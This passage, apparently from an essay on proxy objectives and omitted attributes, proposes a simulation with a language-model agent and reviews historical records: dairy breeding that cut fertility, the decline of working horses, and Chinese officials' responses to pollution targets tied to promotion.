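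| y is staff health, with α = 0.3 | 3 | 300 |

A rise in y in the first version would have two likely explanations. The agent might not have finished optimizing, in which case y should fall when the researchers allow more steps. Or a language model might give weight to the neighbors because of its training, even though its instructions mention only meals. The researchers could test this second explanation by running the same simulation with a simple agent trained only to maximize the proxy. If the simple agent leaves y at zero and the language model doesn't, then the language model's real objective includes y, and how y changes with the budget would help show that objective's curvature.

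Repeating the experiment with weaker and stronger models would separate the effect of capability from that of resources. In the first version, any model that reaches the corner leaves y at zero, so further capability makes no difference. If x and y tend to rise together, y should instead fall as capability increases and rise as the budget grows.

The simulation could not show whether growth makes up for the loss, because the break-even growth factor depends on the formula the researchers choose for true utility, as well as on the final values of x and y. To find out, they would have to show people the outcomes, such as a busy restaurant on a noisy street and a smaller one on a quiet street, and ask which they would rather live beside.

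## Records from farming, transport and government

Farmers and governments have pursued narrow objectives through decades of real growth, a condition no experiment on learning systems has yet reproduced. American breeders raised the milk yield of dairy cows, American farms and cities replaced horses with engines, and Chinese officials competed for promotion by raising local output. Each objective left something out, and official records show what happened to it.

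### Milk yield and fertility

Dairy breeders improve their cows mainly by choosing which bulls will father the next generation. American breeders compare bulls using genetic evaluations from the US Department of Agriculture. Until 1977, these evaluations covered only milk and fat yields, leaving out fertility.

The average American Holstein gave 6,309 kg of milk a year in 1964 and 11,324 kg in 2004, a rise of 79%, according to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019). By 2004, cows also took about 30 days longer to conceive. Both increases were nearly linear.

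A herd at the University of Minnesota makes it unlikely that better feed explains the extra milk or that changes in how farms handle cows explain the lower fertility. One group of its Holsteins has had no selection since 1964, while breeders have selected a second group, kept under the same management, for high yield. Over 40 years, milk yield and fertility did not change in the unselected group, but both followed the national trend in the group bred for milk. This is only one herd, but the comparison comes close to an experiment that varies only the objective.

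Ma and colleagues also compared the DNA of selected and unselected cows. Selection had changed regions of the genome containing 198 genes known to affect fertility. In those regions, the link between higher milk yield and lower pregnancy rates was stronger than in the genome as a whole. Breeders who chose bulls for milk were therefore unintentionally selecting against fertility too.

### How a cow divides her resources

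Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, explain such declines with a theory much like the two-attribute example. An animal has limited energy and nutrients, and what it uses for milk it can't use for reproduction or fighting disease. Milk and fertility can both rise if the supply grows, but they compete for it when it is short. Selection for milk changes how the animal divides these resources, and Rauw and colleagues expect the traits outside the breeding goal to lose resources first.

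The shortage is worst in the weeks after calving, when a high-yielding cow usually can't eat enough to replace what goes into her milk and draws on her body reserves. In one study that Rauw and colleagues describe, cows that gave more than 12,000 kg of milk lost 0.64 points on a five-point scale of fatness in early lactation, compared with 0.38 points for cows that gave less than 6,000 kg. This loss may delay ovulation.

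Richer feed gives the cow more energy and can ease the shortage. But if breeders keep selecting only for milk, they will favor the cows that turn the extra feed into milk, and fertility will improve little.

The evidence for the trade-off was still mixed in 1998. In one 20-year selection experiment, cows bred for milk took 217 days after calving to conceive, compared with 74 days for unselected cows, but the comparison involved only 20 animals. A much larger experiment with Jersey cows found a gap of 11 days (110 against 99), and the selected cows gave 19% more milk. A third experiment found no significant difference in the trend. Rauw and colleagues also cite an earlier review, which found little or no link between yield and fertility in data from before 1970 but more often found a negative link in data from after 1975. One would expect this pattern if cows had some slack at first and lost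 it as yields rose.

Chickens raised for meat had more striking problems than cows, including heart failure and weak legs. Breeders had selected the chickens almost entirely for body weight, and the time between generations was short. Cattle breeders had selected less intensively, over fewer generations and for more traits.

### Why fertility never reached its minimum

A cow produces milk only after she has had a calf, so breeders who cared only about milk would still need cows that conceive. Fertility contributes to milk production just as drivers' health contributes to parcel delivery. Rauw and colleagues similarly say that farm animals in general may not need long reproductive lives but have to be reasonably healthy and able to reproduce.

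A rough calculation shows why the decline could still continue for 40 years. Pregnancy lasts about 280 days, so a cow that conceives 100 days after calving calves every 380 days. A further delay of 30 days lengthens that cycle by 8%. Over the same 40 years, yearly milk yield per cow rose by 79%, so a farmer who was paid for milk had little reason to object.

Turkey breeding came closer to a corner solution. Breeders selected males for weight until the birds were too heavy to mate naturally and injured the hens' backs when they tried. Artificial insemination let breeders keep selecting for weight. Producing turkey meat had required birds that could mate, but once there was a substitute, breeders could let that ability disappear. They still needed males with usable sperm and hens that laid fertile eggs, so those traits survived.

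### Adding fertility to the index

Rauw and colleagues recommended a broader breeding goal, even if production rose more slowly. The United States adopted one in the early 2000s, and official evaluations of daughter pregnancy rate began in 2003. This measure is based on how quickly a bull's daughters become pregnant, expressed as the percentage that do so in each 21-day period. It also became part of lifetime net merit, an index that ranks animals by the profit breeders can expect.

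According to Bisinotto, Peixoto and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes*, the average breeding value of Holstein females for pregnancy rate fell from 20.3% in 1958 to 0.4% in 2003. (Breeding values are relative to a reference population, so this does not mean that hardly any cows conceived.) Including fertility in the index helped stop the decline and eventually reverse it.

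Soon afterward, breeders gained a much more powerful method, genomic selection, which lets them judge a young bull by his DNA instead of waiting years for records of his daughters' milk. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* dates the first official genomic evaluations to January 2009. The time between generations of bulls then fell from seven years to less than two and a half, according to *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds*.

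Rauw and colleagues warned in 1998 that DNA techniques might raise production faster and so worsen the side effects. But by 2009 the index included fertility, and genomic selection sped up its recovery. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, found that genetic trends in fertility and lifespan improved rapidly after genomic selection began. If the index had still left out fertility, genomic selection would probably have accelerated the decline.

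Breeders did not have to give up gains in milk to achieve this. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* puts the genetic correlation between milk yield and the time a cow takes to conceive at about 0.35. At that level, 40 years of selection on milk alone can damage fertility, but some bulls still improve both traits. Breeders who looked only at milk had no reason to prefer those bulls.

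The recovery has other explanations besides the change in the index. Bisinotto and colleagues point out that the recovery coincided with the spread of timed insemination, in which farmers use hormones to control when cows ovulate. Farms also improved cows' health and comfort and kept them cooler in summer. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that since 2000, actual pregnancy rates have risen more than genetic merit has, so management must account for part of the improvement.

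Genes still matter. The same review describes herds that managed all their cows alike. Among cows that had calved once, those in the top quarter for genetic fertility became pregnant 30 days sooner than those in the bottom quarter, and among older cows the gap was 36 days. The recovery in genetic merit is better evidence about the index than the recovery in pregnancies, because a cooler barn can help a cow conceive without improving the genes she passes on.

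### Working horses

Farmers and hauliers kept horses for production. Their objective was profit, which gave no weight to the number of horses. By official counts, American farms had a little over 8 million horses and mules in 1870, about 25 million in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960.

The number tripled in the first 50 years, even in the age of steam. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses had to haul them to and from the station, and new farm machines such as reapers needed horses to pull them, so machines and horses were complements. But tractors and trucks could do the horses' work. From 1920 to 1960 the number of horses and mules on farms fell by about 5% a year while farm output kept growing.

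In the production formulas, the elasticity of substitution between machines and horses went from low to high. Economic growth increased the number of horses before this change and reduced it afterward. Anyone extrapolating from the trend of 1870 to 1920 would have expected the number of horses to keep rising with the economy.

The decline took decades partly because a horse can live for more than 20 years. Farmers could breed fewer foals and let old animals die without replacing them. Along with tractors, cars and trucks contributed to the decline by destroying the market for horses in cities, where many farm-bred animals had gone to work. The hard times of the 1920s and 1930s also affected how much farmers could spend on tractors and earn from breeding horses, so the pace of the decline doesn't measure the effect of engines alone.

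These figures count animals but don't measure how well they lived. A riding horse in 1960 may well have lived better than a horse that pulled a streetcar in 1880. If people value how well each horse lives, the record doesn't show whether that attribute rose or fell.

Horses didn't disappear, because some people like to ride them, race them or keep them for company. For these owners, horses are part of the objective, and growth makes them easier to afford. Recent estimates of the American horse population are well above the 1960 figure, although they also include horses that live off farms. Working horses had no savings, votes or legal rights, so their history is a poor guide to what would happen to people who had all three, but a better guide to how much protection usefulness alone can give.

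### Chinese officials and sulfur dioxide

China's central government decides which local leaders to promote, and for decades it judged them mainly on economic growth. This objective largely left out pollution, which became severe as the economy grew.

A pollution target alone did not change this. *The Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control* compares two of China's five-year plans that called for the same reduction in sulfur dioxide, a pollutant that comes largely from burning coal. Economic growth was healthy in both periods, but emissions rose by 28% under the plan for 2001 to 2005 and fell by 14% under the plan for 2006 to 2010. The first plan did not make clear how the government would judge leaders on pollution or what would happen to those who missed the target, while the second tied their promotion to meeting it.

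In the model's terms, sulfur dioxide was still an omitted attribute in the first period, because missing the target had no clear effect on a leader's promotion. The comparison is imperfect because the government also changed polluters' economic incentives during the second plan.

Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, studied how city leaders responded. They compared cities in zones with stricter pollution rules to other cities, before and after the change in late 2005. The new criterion significantly reduced sulfur dioxide emissions and also reduced economic growth. Leaders could have cut pollution earlier, but doing so would have reduced output, and until then their promotion had depended on output.

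Local officials had a motive to falsify these figures, so independent measurements are important. Stoerk (2018), in *Effectiveness and cost of air pollution control in China*, checked official data against NASA satellite data and found that the policy reduced air pollution by 11%, as the government intended, but that compliance was only rhetorical at first and became real later. Official reports from the early years would therefore have shown an improvement before there was one.

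### Targeted and untargeted water pollution

The plan for 2006 to 2010 also set a target for chemical oxygen demand (COD), which measures how much oxygen it takes to break down the waste in water. It set none for several pollutants more dangerous to health, such as mercury and lead. Pollution levels in rivers are therefore a test of whether officials cleaned up only what the government counted.

Kahn, Li and Zhao (2015), in *Water Pollution Progress at Borders*, focused on places where rivers cross from one province into another. A provincial leader has little reason to keep the water clean there, because the people downstream live in another province. In 2005, average chemical oxygen demand (COD) was 10.49 mg per liter at border stations and 7.04 at stations inside provinces. Under the new rules, leaders could be denied promotion because of pollution at the border too.

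An earlier version of the study, *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (2013), gives results for 499 monitoring stations. The table shows four of the eight measures. The last column is the change since 2004 at border stations minus the change at other stations, adjusted for local economic output.

| Measure | Target? | Average in 2004 | Average in 2010 | Extra change at borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
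| COD | Yes | 8.76 | 4.82 | −3.91 |
| Biochemical oxygen demand | No | 7.64 | 3.72 | −0.52 |
| Ammonia | No | 2.58 | 1.57 | −0.39 |
| Petroleum | No | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

Only COD fell significantly more at the borders, which fits the claim that leaders directed their extra effort at the pollutant that could affect their careers. The ages of provincial Communist Party secretaries also support this claim, since leaders over 60 had little chance of promotion. COD fell sharply at borders where both neighboring secretaries were 60 or younger, but did not fall significantly where both were older.

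Yet the untargeted pollutants did not get worse. Averaged over all stations, petroleum and biochemical oxygen demand fell by a larger percentage than COD did over six years in which average income per person in the areas studied roughly doubled. The claim in the 2013 version's summary that untargeted indicators did not improve is true only of the comparison between border stations and the rest.

The COD target may have contributed to the general improvement, because a paper mill that closes or treats its waste usually releases less of several pollutants at once. Other regulations and newer technology may also have helped. The theorem would predict untargeted pollutants to get worse only if reducing them took resources away from economic growth or from cutting COD, and if officials had not already let them get as bad as they could.

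The border comparison also has weaknesses. For biochemical oxygen demand, the margin of error runs from an extra fall of 2.9 at the borders to an extra rise of 1.8, so officials may have achieved an improvement that the study could not detect. Dissolved oxygen, another untargeted measure, rose significantly more at the borders. This is probably a side benefit of the fall in COD, since cleaner water normally contains more oxygen, although Kahn and colleagues interpret it as worse pollution.

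Some of the improvement at border stations may also have come from moving pollution. Paper mills produced about a third of industrial COD but only about 2.5% of industrial output, and mills that opened after 2005 tended to be farther from border stations than older mills. A mill farther upstream still pollutes the river, although some of its waste breaks down before it reaches the border.

Evidence on air pollution is consistent with the border comparison. *Promotion Incentives and Environmental Regulation*, a study of 286 Chinese cities, finds that tying promotion to pollution targets reduced industrial sulfur dioxide, but that the environmental improvement was limited to targeted pollutants.

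### Meeting the target and stopping

From 2016, most provinces required each city to have acceptable air on a minimum number of days a year, such as 250. Leaders whose cities fell well short risked criticism or damage to their careers, but they gained nothing by exceeding the minimum. They continued to receive more credit for more economic growth, without limit.

Cao, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives*, examined daily air quality in 311 Chinese cities and their surrounding areas from 2015 to 2019. When a city reached its target before the end of the year, its air quality immediately got worse. The decline was larger in cities whose recent economic growth was below their province's median. In cities with higher growth, it was small and not statistically significant.

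An optimizer that treated clean air only as a constraint would behave this way. But leaders who had worked in the same area before, or had risen through its local government, let the air deteriorate less. They seem to have cared somewhat about the place itself, and so to have given clean air, the omitted attribute, a small weight.

When a city could no longer meet its target, its air improved, probably because punishment depended on the size of the shortfall. If the penalty had been the same for any failure, leaders would have had no reason to keep trying once they knew they would fail.

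Even with floors of this kind, China's air pollution fell by 40% between 2013 and 2020, according to an estimate cited by Cao and colleagues, while the economy grew by about 6.5% a year. Automatic monitors, which the central government introduced to stop local officials from altering the data, made the targets much harder to evade.

Even accurate monitors cover only some places. A river station measures pollution from upstream, and Cao and colleagues mention a study in which officials regulated factories just upstream of stations more strictly than those just downstream. The University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* describes a similar split between companies. Those the central government tracked became less productive under strict enforcement, while others continued to pollute.

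A target for a total can also leave out how that total is divided. *Rural-Urban Inequality in Pollution Control in China* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied China's 2006 sulfur dioxide rules, which set a reduction target for each prefecture, an area that includes both urban and rural counties. For every 1% reduction the rules required, emissions fell by 0.71% less in rural counties than in urban ones, and illness was 0.35% higher. The rural counties gained no detectable output or jobs in return.

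### What such records can test

The most informative comparisons in these records are those in which the objective differed and much else stayed the same: the two groups of cows in Minnesota, the two five-year plans, and the periods before and after the date a city met its target. They are good evidence that leaving an attribute out of an objective can harm that attribute, and that adding it can reverse the harm while output continues to grow.

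These records are much weaker evidence about where an omitted attribute would end up. Dairy fertility stayed well above its minimum, but breeders also needed calves, and many farmers presumably cared about their animals. People then changed the index before anyone could see how much further fertility would fall. An attribute can survive because it is useful, because someone values it, or because the optimizer has not finished, and a historical record rarely shows which reason applies.

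The records also don't isolate the effect of a larger budget. Engines made the economy richer and replaced horses at the same time. Genomic selection made breeders more capable just after they had adopted a better objective. Separating these changes would require a second country that grew equally fast but kept its old objective and technology.

The records show that people notice some failures and correct them, as the argument from historical precedent holds, but the correction can be slow. American breeders selected Holsteins for about 40 years before fertility entered the official evaluations. That was about six generations of bulls, at seven years per generation. A generation now takes two and a half years, so the same delay would span 16 generations and allow much more damage.

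We also know about these attributes only because people recorded them. Farmers wrote down when their cows conceived because they needed to know when to expect calves. If selection for milk had also made cows less playful, no official series would show it. Attributes that improved by accident are just as easy to overlook, so we can't use a handful of well-documented cases to estimate how often growth under a narrow objective harms the attributes the objective leaves out.
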